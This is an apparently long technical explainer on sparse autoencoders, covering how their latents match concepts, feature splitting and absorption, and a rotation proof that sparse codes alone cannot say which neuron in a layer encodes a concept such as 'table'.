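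Good reconstruction and good names are also not enough for a good explanation of the layer. When Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% of the loss, they used the latents' real values. A stricter test would use only values predicted from the names. Bricken and colleagues proposed this test but did not run it, because the language model would have to make a separate prediction for every latent at every token. They estimated that testing 100,000 latents on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at the prices of the time.

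### Detection, separation and approximation

Part of the difficulty is that "the latent matches the concept" can mean different things. Zhang and colleagues define a concept as a set of examples, such as all the activation vectors that come from tables. A latent also picks out a set, the vectors on which it is active, and so does a group of latents, if we take the vectors on which every member of the group is active. They then distinguish three kinds of match:

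- The latents *detect* a concept if they are all active on every example of it, whatever else they respond to.
- They *separate* it if, in addition, at least one of them is inactive on every other vector in the data.
- They *approximate* it if their joint region also fits the concept closely in the rest of the activation space, where the data contain no vectors. A tolerance ε sets how much mismatch is acceptable.

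A layer with a single neuron can show the difference. Suppose tables give the neuron values between 2 and 3, while everything else gives values between 0 and 1 or between 5 and 6. One latent is active above 1.5 and another is active below 4. Each detects "table", but neither separates it, because the first is also active for the high values and the second for the low ones. No single ReLU latent could separate tables, since it is active for everything on one side of a boundary and there are other things on both sides of the tables. Both latents are active together only between 1.5 and 4, where the only examples are tables, so the pair separates the concept. The pair approximates "table" only loosely, because both latents would also be active for an unfamiliar object with a value of 3.8.

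Zhang and colleagues prove when such matches are possible, though training may not find them. A single ReLU latent can separate a concept only with the flat boundary described earlier, but a group of latents can separate one if nothing else lies between the concept's own examples. So no group can separate a concept whose examples form a ring around another concept.

Experiments with trained SAEs confirm that groups often match a concept better than single latents. Zhang and colleagues measured the match with the *F1 score*, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a latent or group responds to most examples of a concept and little else. In artificial data, the best single ReLU latent for a concept surrounded by others scored 0.405, and a group of seven scored 0.887. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, the score rose from 0.446 with one latent to 0.768 with five. But for 12 of 15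 concepts in real images and reviews, the highest score overall came from a single TopK latent, which can be active in a region that isn't just one side of a flat boundary.

Zhang and colleagues also used about 169,000 tokens, each labelled by its first letters, to test 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they looked for the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these latents matched their letter closely. A latent for "b" might also fire on "getBean" and "listBox", in which case "b near the start" would describe it better than "starts with b". No simple description worked well for such latents. A rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. A description can therefore score well on held-out tokens and still be wrong about much of what the latent does.

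One concept can activate several latents, and one latent can cover several concepts, so the match can depend on whether the search starts from a concept or a latent. Zhang and colleagues showed this with artificial concepts that overlapped. They found the best group of latents for each concept, then looked for the concept that best described that group. When the region where a concept's latents were all active contained another whole concept, the second search returned the original concept only about a fifth of the time. In the test with letters and prefixes, 0.3% of the concepts matched a latent whose own best match was the same concept.

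The mismatch may not be a flaw in the SAE. As Zhang and colleagues note, other researchers have argued that networks hold concepts people have no words for. Some of the structure Zhang and colleagues found made sense without labels. When they paired specific latents with slightly broader ones that contained most of the specific latents' tokens, 70% of the pairs formed a sensible hierarchy, such as Reuters and CNN under news media. Spelling is also a narrow test, and the exact concept "starts with b" may be of little use in a language model. Even so, the mismatch makes "these latents cover tables" a much safer claim about the scene classifier than "this latent is the table latent".

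### Splitting and absorption

Two kinds of mismatch between latents and concepts have names. One is *feature splitting*, in which a broad latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64. With 4,096 they found the three mentioned earlier: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 they found many more. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Some of these distinctions affect the network's predictions. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely, while a narrower latent for "the" in machine-learning texts did the same for "dataset" and "classifier".

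Bricken and colleagues regard splitting as fairly harmless. They conjecture that the network has a fixed set of true features, many of them closely related, and that a small dictionary merges the related ones. If so, a small dictionary would be a summary of a large one, and the choice of size would matter less. But they acknowledge that the latents do not form a neat tree, since some merge as others split.

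Training a sparse autoencoder to use few active latents can make it merge features that always occur together and, in a large dictionary, also merge independent ones. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents needs two active latents for a blue square, while a dictionary of nine, with one latent for each combination, needs only one.

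*Feature absorption* also results from the preference for short codes. A general latent does not fire on some examples of its concept because a more specific latent already encodes the concept there. Suppose the layer represents "table" by the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for a dining table, so a dining table gives the vector (1, 1). An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2λ. If the second latent instead has the direction (0.707, 0.707), it can rebuild the same vector alone at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both codes are exact, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty. The "table" latent then fires on desks and coffee tables but not on dining tables, although the layer represents all of them as tables.

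Zhang and colleagues found that absorption in a real model is messier than this. In one TopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the latent for "s" missed 682 tokens that start with the letter. Another latent, for the fragment "st", fired on 306 of them, but it also fired on "estanding", which does not start with "s". Almost none of the absorbing latents covered only part of the general latent's concept, and about half of the tokens they fired on did not start with the letter. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that absorption can be an overlap between two of the model's own concepts, even when neither is a special case of the other.

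Absorption also depends on how many latents can be active. When Zhang and colleagues used SAEs with more active latents, the chance that the general latent fired along with the specific one rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then 0.99. At the highest setting, however, the general latent became polysemantic. When the general latent was silent in the TopK SAEs, it usually still had a positive pre-activation but did not rank in the top k, so the sparse code left out information that was present in the SAE.

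### Whether the network uses the latents

A latent's effects on the rest of the network provide an independent check on its name, and they are fairly easy to measure in the one-layer model. Multiplying the latent's feature direction by the network's output weights shows roughly which tokens the latent makes more or less likely. For the Arabic script latent, Bricken and colleagues found that a small group of tokens stood out, all of them Arabic characters or pieces of them.

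Such weights could overstate the latent's role, for instance if it were active only where those tokens were already very unlikely. The removal experiment described earlier helps to rule this out, because removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. In one text, removal also made the model better at predicting a full stop, which makes sense because full stops occur in other scripts too. Bricken and colleagues also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, held the latent at the highest value they had observed, and let the model continue. The continuation matched the latent's name.

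Removing a latent gives better evidence than artificially activating it, because a network may react to a strong push along a direction that it hardly uses in normal operation. Removal tests whether the latent contributes on ordinary text. Both tests are most convincing in a one-layer model, where a latent affects the output almost directly. In a deeper network, later layers can transform or cancel the effect, and Bricken and colleagues concede that there is no watertight argument that larger activations have larger effects there.

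Even a latent that the network uses may play a different role from the one its name suggests. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet related to deception and power-seeking, but they caution that knowing about lies is different from being capable of lying, and that both differ from actually lying. Similarly, a "table" latent may help the scene classifier recognise dining rooms without helping it recognise tables.

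### Trained dictionaries against random ones

The patterns an SAE finds might come mostly from the data or from the SAE itself, rather than from what the network has learned. To test whether the data alone could produce them, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of the transformer's weight matrices, which kept the weights but destroyed their learned arrangement, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the team could not find interpretations of them that made much sense. They concluded that training had given the original network a richer structure than the data alone would produce.

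Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomized the SAE. They worked with a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- The *frozen decoder* has random feature directions that never change, so only the encoder and biases can learn.
- The *frozen encoder* has random encoder rows, so the SAE can learn only the latents' thresholds and the decoder.
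- The *soft-frozen decoder* starts with random feature directions and can adjust them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The ordinary SAEs often scored little or no better than the frozen versions on the standard tests, which suggests that these tests do not measure whether an SAE has found the network's own features. In one test, a language model wrote descriptions of 200 random latents from each SAE and then used them to predict which texts would activate the latents. Its accuracy was 0.90 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen version. In another test, a simple classifier tried to recognise properties such as sentiment or language from a single latent. With 225 active latents per token, the ordinary SAE and the frozen-decoder version both scored 0.70.

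A third test measured how well the latents can be used to control the network's behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues swapped latent values between pairs such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still say its people speak French. They scored how often the intended fact changed while other facts stayed the same. Ordinary BatchTopK SAEs scored between 0.72 and 0.74 at the higher numbers of active latents, and the soft-frozen version reached 0.78. This test relies on a trained mask to select which latents to swap, so it can succeed even if individual latents have no clear meaning.

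Soft-frozen directions are only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6, which leaves a lot of room for learning across thousands of latents. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on some tests. With 160 active latents, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance and the soft-frozen version 79%, but the frozen decoder explained only 58% and the frozen encoder 60%. The frozen decoder scored only 0.57 to 0.62 at changing facts, and only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7. So training does improve a dictionary, but the improvement barely shows up in several popular tests. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of these tests and say explicitly that they are not a verdict against SAEs.

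Suppose the "table" latent has a random feature direction but still fires reliably on tables. Its encoder has learned to detect tables from the layer's activations, so the layer contains that information in a form that a single row of weights can pick out. That is enough to answer the layer question in its weakest form. But the latent's feature direction need not resemble the direction in which the network represents tables. We can't tell from a description of when a latent fires whether the two directions match, which is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about neurons from the decoder.

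### Whether there is one right list

If each network had a single set of true features, different SAEs should find it. Bricken and colleagues found some early evidence of this when they trained a second one-layer transformer from a different random start, trained an SAE on it, and looked for the closest counterpart of each latent in their main dictionary. The Arabic script latent had a counterpart with a correlation of 0.91. The median across all latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the neurons of the two networks. Dictionaries are thus more reproducible than neurons, although half of the latents had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues cite later studies in which SAEs were sensitive to their settings and random starting points.

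Leask and colleagues examined more directly whether a single right list exists. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). To test completeness, they used a method called *stitching*, adding latents from a larger SAE one at a time to a smaller one. The reconstruction improves if the new latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and gets worse if that information was already there and is now counted twice. The outcome depended largely on whether the new latent's feature direction resembled one already in the smaller SAE.

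In GPT-2 small, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 latents. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". On inputs that activate that latent, the squared error of the smaller SAE rose by 0.59, about twice the rise for the larger SAE. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing some features entirely, rather than just merging them into broader ones. There was also no sign that the largest dictionary was complete, since the error was still falling at 98,304 latents.

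To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a first one. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 latents and described each feature direction with about four of them. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. To check these breakdowns, they gave a language model descriptions of the parts and asked it to choose the original latent from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of smaller SAEs trained on the same layer, as one would expect if larger SAEs combine features that smaller ones represent separately.

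The breakdown is only partial, because the meta-SAE explained just 55% of the variance in the feature directions. It also does not rule out that the network treats Einstein as a unit, since the Einstein direction could share components with the directions for science and Germany because the network has similar uses for all three. But it undermines the assumption that a larger dictionary always gets closer to the network's basic features.

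The type of SAE matters as well as its size. Hindupur and colleagues measured the limits described earlier on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had a perfect F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never exceeded 0.5 for one that no line could separate. In another experiment, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The other SAEs could use more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

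Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle both problems. Each latent has a learned reference point, and its activity depends on how close the activation vector is to that point compared with the reference points of other latents. The number of active latents can vary. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, its latents also matched the ten object classes in the data better than those of the other SAEs, with perfect scores for tench, English springers, French horns and gas pumps. This was a fairly easy test, since there were only ten classes, all mutually exclusive, and the SAEs had just 200 latents. Hindupur and colleagues argue that researchers should choose an SAE to suit the way a network arranges its concepts, and they do not claim that SpaDE is best in general. Choosing this way is difficult when that arrangement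 is what researchers are trying to discover.

Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try dictionaries of several sizes and choose the one that best suits their task. This works well when someone has a particular concept in mind and can test the latents that seem to match it, but it does not make the dictionary a complete list of the layer's concepts. If no latent for the scene classifier's layer responds clearly to tables, the dictionary may be too small, its latents may have the wrong shape for the concept, or narrower latents for desks and dining tables may have divided the concept among them. A well-tested "table" latent is therefore good evidence that the layer represents tables, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it does not.

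## Why the sparse code names no neuron

Suppose every test confirms that the scene classifier's "table" latent is active on tables and little else. La Rosa and Gilpin claim that we still can't tell which neuron recognises tables, because the sparse representation covers the whole layer. They don't prove this, but for the sparse code a short proof shows that two layers whose neurons play different roles can have exactly the same code.

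### Two layers with one code

We can turn a layer A into a layer B by multiplying each of A's activation vectors x by an orthogonal matrix Q, so that x′ = Qx. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, and its transpose Qᵀ undoes this. Each neuron's activation in B is a weighted sum of the activations in A. As with the word embeddings described earlier, the network's outputs stay the same if we also replace the next weight matrix W with WQᵀ.

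Now take any SAE for A, in the form that Bricken and colleagues used, and rotate it along with the layer:

Wₑ′ = WₑQᵀ, dᵢ′ = Qdᵢ, b′ = Qb

The encoder bias bₑ stays as it is. The pre-activations for B are

Wₑ′(x′ − b′) + bₑ = WₑQᵀ(Qx − Qb) + bₑ = Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ

which are the pre-activations for A. Every latent therefore has the same value in both SAEs, whether the SAE uses ReLU, TopK or JumpReLU, since all three rules depend only on the pre-activations. The decoder for B adds up the same latent values with rotated directions, so its reconstruction is Qx̂. The error is Q(x − x̂), which has the same length as x − x̂. The sparsity penalty depends only on the latent values, so it stays the same too, and the rotated feature directions still have length 1. Because we can also rotate back, each SAE for either layer has a counterpart for the other with the same loss, and the lowest possible loss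 is the same for both.

The latents' names also stay the same, because researchers name a latent from the inputs that activate it, and those have not changed. Some also use its effect on the network's output, which is unchanged because the Qᵀ in the next weights cancels the Q in the feature direction. For the same reason, the argument applies to an end-to-end SAE, whose loss depends on the network's later behaviour.

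For example, in a two-neuron layer A, "table" lies along (1, 0) and "chair" along (0, 1). Layer B is the same layer rotated by 45 degrees, which puts "table" along (0.707, 0.707) and "chair" along (−0.707, 0.707).

| Picture | Neurons in A | Neurons in B | Sparse code for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table at 2 | (2, 0) | (1.414, 1.414) | (2, 0) |
| Chair at 1 | (0, 1) | (−0.707, 0.707) | (0, 1) |
| Table at 2, chair at 1 | (2, 1) | (0.707, 2.121) | (2, 1) |

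In A, neuron 1 responds only to tables and neuron 2 only to chairs. In B, a table raises both neurons, while a chair raises neuron 2 and lowers neuron 1. If a neuron fires when its value exceeds 1, neuron 1 in B fires for a table alone but not for a table with a chair.

The codes, the latents' names and the loss are the same for A and B, so any rule that uses only these to pick a neuron must give the same answer for both layers. But "neuron 1 alone responds to tables" is correct for A and wrong for B. In the simplest case, the matrix Q swaps two neurons, which moves "table" from neuron 1 to neuron 2 without changing the code.

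This proves the weakest version of La Rosa and Gilpin's claim, that the SAE's output does not contain the answer. It does not prove that the trained SAE lacks the answer, because the rotation changes the SAE's weights. The decoder column for "table" is (1, 0) in one SAE and (0.707, 0.707) in the other, so the decoder is enough to tell the two layers apart. Reading neurons from the decoder of a real SAE is harder.

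### Scaling and the optimiser

The proof compares SAEs with equal losses, but training might not find matching SAEs for the two layers because some common training steps depend on the neuron axes.

One is scaling each neuron separately, for example by dividing its activations by their standard deviation. Suppose the strengths of "table" and "chair" in the example above vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. In A, this scaling halves the table's values and leaves the chair's unchanged. In B, both neurons have a standard deviation of about 1.58, so the scaling shrinks both concepts equally. An SAE trained on the scaled vectors would then put more weight on errors about chairs in A than in B. Rescaling whole vectors to length 1, as Gao and colleagues did, avoids this problem because it works the same way in any rotated coordinate system.

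The optimiser, the rule that turns the slope of the loss into changes in the weights, can also break the symmetry. Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus explain how in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. If we rotate a network's parameters, train it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and then reverse the rotation, we get the same model as if we hadn't rotated them, because each step is proportional to the slope. Adam, a more widely used optimiser, scales each weight's step using statistics of that weight's own slopes. Its first step moves every weight with a nonzero slope by about the same amount. If the slopes for two weights are 3 and 4, SGD moves along (3, 4) and Adam along (1, 1). If we first rotate the coordinates so that the slopes are 5 and 0, Adam moves only along the first axis, which is the direction (3, 4) in the original coordinates. The rotation has changed Adam's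 path but not SGD's.

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs with Adam and drew each starting weight independently from a uniform range. A latent's possible starting weights therefore fill a cube, whose corners point in particular directions. So in practice, SAEs trained on A and B could learn somewhat different dictionaries. The differences might even help show whether concepts tend to lie along single neurons.

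The sparse codes cannot identify a neuron, because swapping neurons remains an exact symmetry of training. Adam uses the same update rule for every weight, the starting weights all come from the same range, and each neuron keeps its standard deviation when swapped. If we swap two neurons and their corresponding starting weights, training gives the same codes, apart from rounding errors.

### What makes a neuron's axis special

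A layer with an elementwise nonlinearity has a privileged basis, so its neurons are not arbitrary axes, and it makes sense to ask which neuron recognises tables. The proof would imply otherwise only if the network had no preferred axes either.

Layer B, for instance, could not be the output of ReLU neurons, because a chair on its own gives neuron 1 a negative value (−0.707). But even if we know that a layer consists of ReLU neurons, we can't tell from the sparse code whether one neuron carries "table" or two do. Suppose a layer has four ReLU neurons, of which neuron 1 carries "table", neuron 2 carries "chair" and the other two never fire. In a second such layer, "table" is spread equally over neurons 1 and 3, and "chair" over neurons 2 and 4. With "table" at 2 and "chair" at 1, the activation vectors are (2, 1, 0, 0) and (1.414, 0.707, 1.414, 0.707). ReLU neurons can produce both layers,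 and a rotation turns one into the other, so the code is (2, 1) for both.

But the example with a negative value shows that most rotations of a ReLU layer produce something that isn't a ReLU layer. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which changes of coordinates a ReLU allows. An invertible matrix applied before the nonlinearity qualifies if some matrix applied after it gives the same result. For the ReLU, the only such matrices reorder the neurons, multiply each by a positive number, or do both.

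We can check that the 45-degree rotation fails by using the inputs (1, −1) and (1, 0), which both become (1, 0) after a ReLU. If we rotate them first, they become (1.414, 0) and (0.707, 0.707), and the ReLU leaves these unchanged. No matrix applied after the original ReLU can reproduce both results, because it would have to turn (1, 0) into two different vectors. The rotation in the proof comes after the ReLU, so a later layer can undo it. This one comes before the ReLU, where a later layer generally can't undo it.

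Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a five-layer image network. They transformed the weights of one layer before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. The network lost much less accuracy when the transformation only reordered and rescaled neurons than when it was a random rotation.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) points out that activations may cluster along the axes of a privileged basis, but Elhage and colleagues say that such a basis does not guarantee that features will line up with neurons.

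Comparing separately trained networks is one way to test how closely features line up with neurons. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another with the same design but different random starting weights. When the connection could be any linear map with a bias, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. When the connection could only match neurons one to one and rescale them, the combined network lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy at all but one of the layers they tried. Matching neurons should have worked far worse if the features lay along arbitrary directions, but the remaining gap suggests that some of the information is spread over groups of neurons.

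The SAE's loss does not favor neuron axes over other directions. The squared error weights every direction in the layer equally, and the sparsity penalty applies to latents, not neurons. An SAE can still learn feature directions along neuron axes if the layer's features lie there, but this alignment does not itself lower the loss.

### Rotating a layer of AlexNet

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how much interpretability depends on the neuron axes. They trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, on 2.4 million photographs to classify scenes, and studied the 256 channels of its fifth convolutional layer. They scored each channel's overlap with each annotated concept by IoU, then counted *unique detectors*, the number of different concepts that matched at least one channel. Two channels that both detected lamps would count once.

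Earlier research had found no difference in interpretability between individual high-level units and random combinations of them. If interpretable concepts lie in most directions, rotating the channel axes should change which concepts match individual channels but not greatly change how many do. If training instead lines concepts up with individual channels, that number should fall.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the layer's 256-dimensional space, and the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. They also increased the rotation in small steps from none to the full one, and the number decreased as the rotation grew.

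The rotation did not change the network's accuracy. Bau and colleagues did not need to measure this, because the rest of the network can undo the rotation exactly, as in the proof above. They conclude that a layer's interpretability is distinct from its ability to tell scenes apart, and that researchers have to measure it separately.

By the proof above, an SAE for the original layer has a counterpart for the rotated layer with the same codes and the same loss. The original channels match five times as many concepts as the rotated ones, but this difference would not show up in the sparse codes.

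Bau and colleagues compared the channels only with random directions, so their result shows that channels match concepts much better than random directions do, but not whether other directions would do better still. A feature direction from an SAE is not random, and it could match "table" more closely than any channel does. The count also depends on the concepts in their dataset, since a channel that responds to something nobody annotated will not score well. Even random mixtures of channels sometimes match a concept, since a fifth of the detectors remained after the 80% fall.

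Godfrey and colleagues tested whether the nonlinearity was responsible for the alignment, which Bau and colleagues had not done. They repeated the rotation on three newer networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects. In an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU to the output of each block, interpretability again fell as the rotation increased. They then trained a ResNet-50 without that ReLU, and rotating its output did not reduce the number of interpretable units. In a ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function at that point, rotation increased the number.

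The comparison between the two ResNets is good evidence that the ReLU helps align concepts with neurons. It is more informative than the comparison with the ConvNeXt, which differs in other ways too. But the networks without the ReLU had far fewer units that matched a concept in any basis, so its absence did more than leave the same concepts pointing in arbitrary directions.

Arora and colleagues found related evidence in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for small sets of units that could account for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs when they held all other units at their average values. They needed about a hundredth as many units with the MLP activations, which come straight after an elementwise nonlinearity, as with the MLP outputs. They suggest that the privileged basis explains the difference. It may well do so, but this comparison is a less direct test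 than a rotation, because the MLP also reduces the number of dimensions between these two points.

### Coordinates of the residual stream

MLP outputs go into the residual stream, where there is less reason to treat the coordinates as units, because the weights that read from and write to the stream can absorb a rotation. In theory, then, a feature should be no more likely to lie along a coordinate than along any other direction. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a feature of length 1 would typically contribute about 0.028 to each.

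In practice, a few coordinates have extremely large values. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah studied this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), using a language model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of that size. They called any value above 6 or below −6 an outlier and found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with outliers. They also computed *kurtosis*, a measure of how much extreme values dominate a set of numbers. If features lay in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations.

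These axes are therefore statistically special, but the model's performance does not depend on them. Layer normalisation in a standard transformer does depend slightly on the coordinates, but when Elhage, Lasenby and Olah replaced it with a version that does not, the model performed just as well and still had outliers. They then rotated the residual stream of the trained model and adjusted all the weights to match, which hardly changed its loss. They also trained a model with a different random rotation at every point where a layer reads or writes, and it performed about as well as the original.

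They suspected Adam by elimination but did not claim to have proved it. Caples and Neuhaus tested the idea by training the same 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with SGD. They report that *excess* kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, even though both models reached the same loss, which took SGD about 16 times as many steps. They call the result conclusive. It is strong evidence for a model of this size, but they tested only one small model and do not know how Adam produces the effect.

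If someone finds that coordinate 700 of a residual stream responds to tables, this may be a real fact about that model, but the optimiser may have caused it, rather than anything the network computes coordinate by coordinate. An outlier coordinate also doesn't have to represent a nameable concept. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that SAE features line up with the outlier coordinates, but give no figures.

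Asking which neuron represents a concept makes more sense for MLP neurons. In his replication of Bricken and colleagues' work, Nanda also used kurtosis and found that the neuron basis was still privileged, although most of the SAE's feature directions were spread over many neurons. The question is also reasonable for La Rosa and Gilpin's convolutional channels. It is doubtful for the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, whether or not an SAE could answer it, because those SAEs use the residual stream.

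## Tracing a latent back to neurons

The rotation that leaves the sparse code unchanged does change the decoder, which allows an objection to La Rosa and Gilpin's claim. An SAE that reconstructs the activations of a layer's neurons has a decoder weight for every pair of latent and neuron, so anyone with the trained SAE can look up how much the "table" latent adds to each neuron. If those weights are enough to find the neurons that recognise tables, the claim is true of the sparse code but false of the SAE as a whole.

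### One sum for each neuron

So far we have read the decoder one column at a time, with each column giving a latent's feature direction. We can also read it across the columns. Let Dⱼᵢ be the entry for neuron j in the feature direction of latent i. The reconstruction of neuron j is then a sum over the latents:

xⱼ ≈ bⱼ + f₁Dⱼ₁ + f₂Dⱼ₂ + … + fₘDⱼₘ

*FaithfulSAE* (2025) describes the matrix in both ways, as giving the direction of each latent and as giving what each latent contributes to the reconstructed activations.

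Suppose a neuron in the scene classifier has bⱼ = 0.2, and three latents are active on a photograph of a dining room. "Table" has a value of 3 and a decoder weight of 0.5 for this neuron, "chair" has 2 and 0.4, and "lamp" has 4 and −0.1. The reconstructed activation is 0.2 + 1.5 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 2.1, and "table" contributes the most to it. We need the decoder weights to work this out, because the sparse code, (3, 2, 4), contains only the latents' values.

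The sum describes the neuron's reconstructed activation, so it is only as accurate as that reconstruction. An SAE can explain most of a layer's variance and still reconstruct one neuron badly. Suppose one neuron's activations have a variance of 9 and another's have a variance of 1. An SAE that reconstructs the first perfectly and always outputs the average for the second still explains 90% of their total variance. We could then learn nothing about the second neuron from the SAE's decoder.

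### Four measures that can disagree

We can measure at least four different links between a latent and a neuron. The *decoder weight* Dⱼᵢ is the change in the neuron's reconstructed activation when the latent rises by 1. The *encoder weight* is the change in the latent's pre-activation when the neuron rises by 1. The *activation correlation* measures whether the two rise and fall together over a dataset. The *ablation effect* is the change in the latent when we set the neuron to zero on a given input.

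These measures can disagree even in a layer with two neurons. Suppose "table" has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "chair" has the direction (0, 1), so tables raise both neurons and chairs raise only neuron 2. With two features and two neurons, an encoder can separate the features exactly, using the row (1.67, 0) for "table" and (−1.33, 1) for "chair". Suppose also that tables appear in 10% of pictures and chairs in 40%, independently and always at strength 1.

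| Measure for the "table" latent | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder weight | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Encoder weight | 1.67 | 0 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Change in the latent if the neuron is set to 0 when a table is present | −1 | 0 |

Neuron 2, which responds most often to chairs, ranks highest by the decoder, while neuron 1, which responds only to tables, ranks highest by the other three measures. The "table" direction has a large component along neuron 2, but that neuron's activation is a poor indicator of whether a table is present, so its encoder weight is zero.

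The encoder can mislead too, because a latent may have a large encoder weight for a neuron that its concept doesn't affect. The "chair" latent has an encoder weight of −1.33 for neuron 1, although chairs never affect that neuron. The negative weight subtracts the part of neuron 2's activation that a table would have caused. This matters in practice because trained encoder rows can differ a lot from the feature directions, as Nanda found in his replication.

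Unlike a decoder weight, correlation adjusts for scale. A decoder weight of 0.5 means much more for a neuron whose activations vary between 0 and 1 than for one that reaches 50. If the latents are uncorrelated with one another and the reconstruction is exact, the correlation between latent i and neuron j equals Dⱼᵢ times the latent's standard deviation divided by the neuron's. For neuron 2 in the example, that is 0.8 × 0.3 / 0.545 = 0.44. But a latent for a rare concept has a small standard deviation, so its correlation with a neuron whose activations vary widely will be low even if its decoder weight is high.

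For an SAE trained on the same layer, we can calculate the ablation effect without running the network again. Setting neuron j to zero lowers the latent's pre-activation by the encoder weight times the neuron's activation, here 1.67 × 0.6 = 1. The latent's activation function then determines how much its activation changes. If the SAE is trained on a later layer, we must set the neuron to zero and run the rest of the network, because the layers in between can pass the effect on or cancel it. Ablation shows whether the latent depends on the neuron, but not what else makes the neuron fire. The published comparisons below rely mainly on weights and correlations.

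### Arabic script, DNA, base64 and Hebrew

In the most detailed comparison for single latents, Bricken and colleagues looked for a neuron that matched their Arabic script latent, to check that the SAE had not simply found a neuron that was already easy to interpret. They first searched, without using the SAE, for neurons with Arabic script among the 20 inputs that activate them most. They found only one among the 512 neurons, and its top 20 inputs included one example in Arabic, 18 in English and one in Cyrillic.

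In the Arabic latent's decoder, 27 neurons have weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value. If one neuron carried the concept alone, its weight would be 1 or −1 and all the others would be 0. A random direction in a layer of 512 neurons would have about 12 weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value, so the Arabic direction is far closer to a random spread than to a single neuron.

The three largest weights were all negative, so the latent lowers the reconstructed activations of those three neurons when it is active. The neurons may be less active on Arabic text than usual, or the negative weights may offset what other latents add. In either case, it would not make sense to say that the neuron with the largest weight recognises Arabic.

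The 27 neurons could still have largely cancelled one another out, leaving a slightly sharpened version of one neuron. To test this, Bricken and colleagues computed the correlation between the latent and every neuron over about 40 million examples. The most strongly correlated was neuron 489, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic makes up only a small fraction of the text that activates it, and it raises the probability of many Russian and Korean tokens. This mixture makes sense if the layer uses superposition. A passage is rarely in two languages at once, so features for different languages can share a neuron with little interference.

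Another latent responds to DNA sequences written as long strings of A, T, C and G. It correlates most with neuron 67, but its highest decoder weight is for neuron 227. Neither neuron is specific to DNA, which makes up a tiny part of the text that activates neuron 67 and does not appear among the top examples for neuron 227. Bricken and colleagues trust correlation more than decoder weight, because in earlier experiments it occasionally revealed a similar-looking neuron that the decoder weights had missed. They suspect the weights missed these neurons because neurons differ in scale.

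The best match for the base64 latent was neuron 470, with a correlation of 0.18. This neuron responds to base64, but also to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses, and its main effect on the output is to make filename endings more likely. The best match for the Hebrew latent was neuron 489 again, with a correlation of only 0.1. A search for neurons with Hebrew letters in their top examples found none. If we labelled each neuron with the latents that match it best, neuron 489 would be labelled both Arabic and Hebrew, and neither label would describe most of what it responds to.

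Although these four latents were hand-picked from a one-layer model, they are enough to show that an SAE can find concepts that no single neuron represents, which is what Bricken and colleagues set out to establish. They also show that the decoder can be used to trace a latent back to neurons, even if the result is a list of 27 neurons with none clearly dominant.

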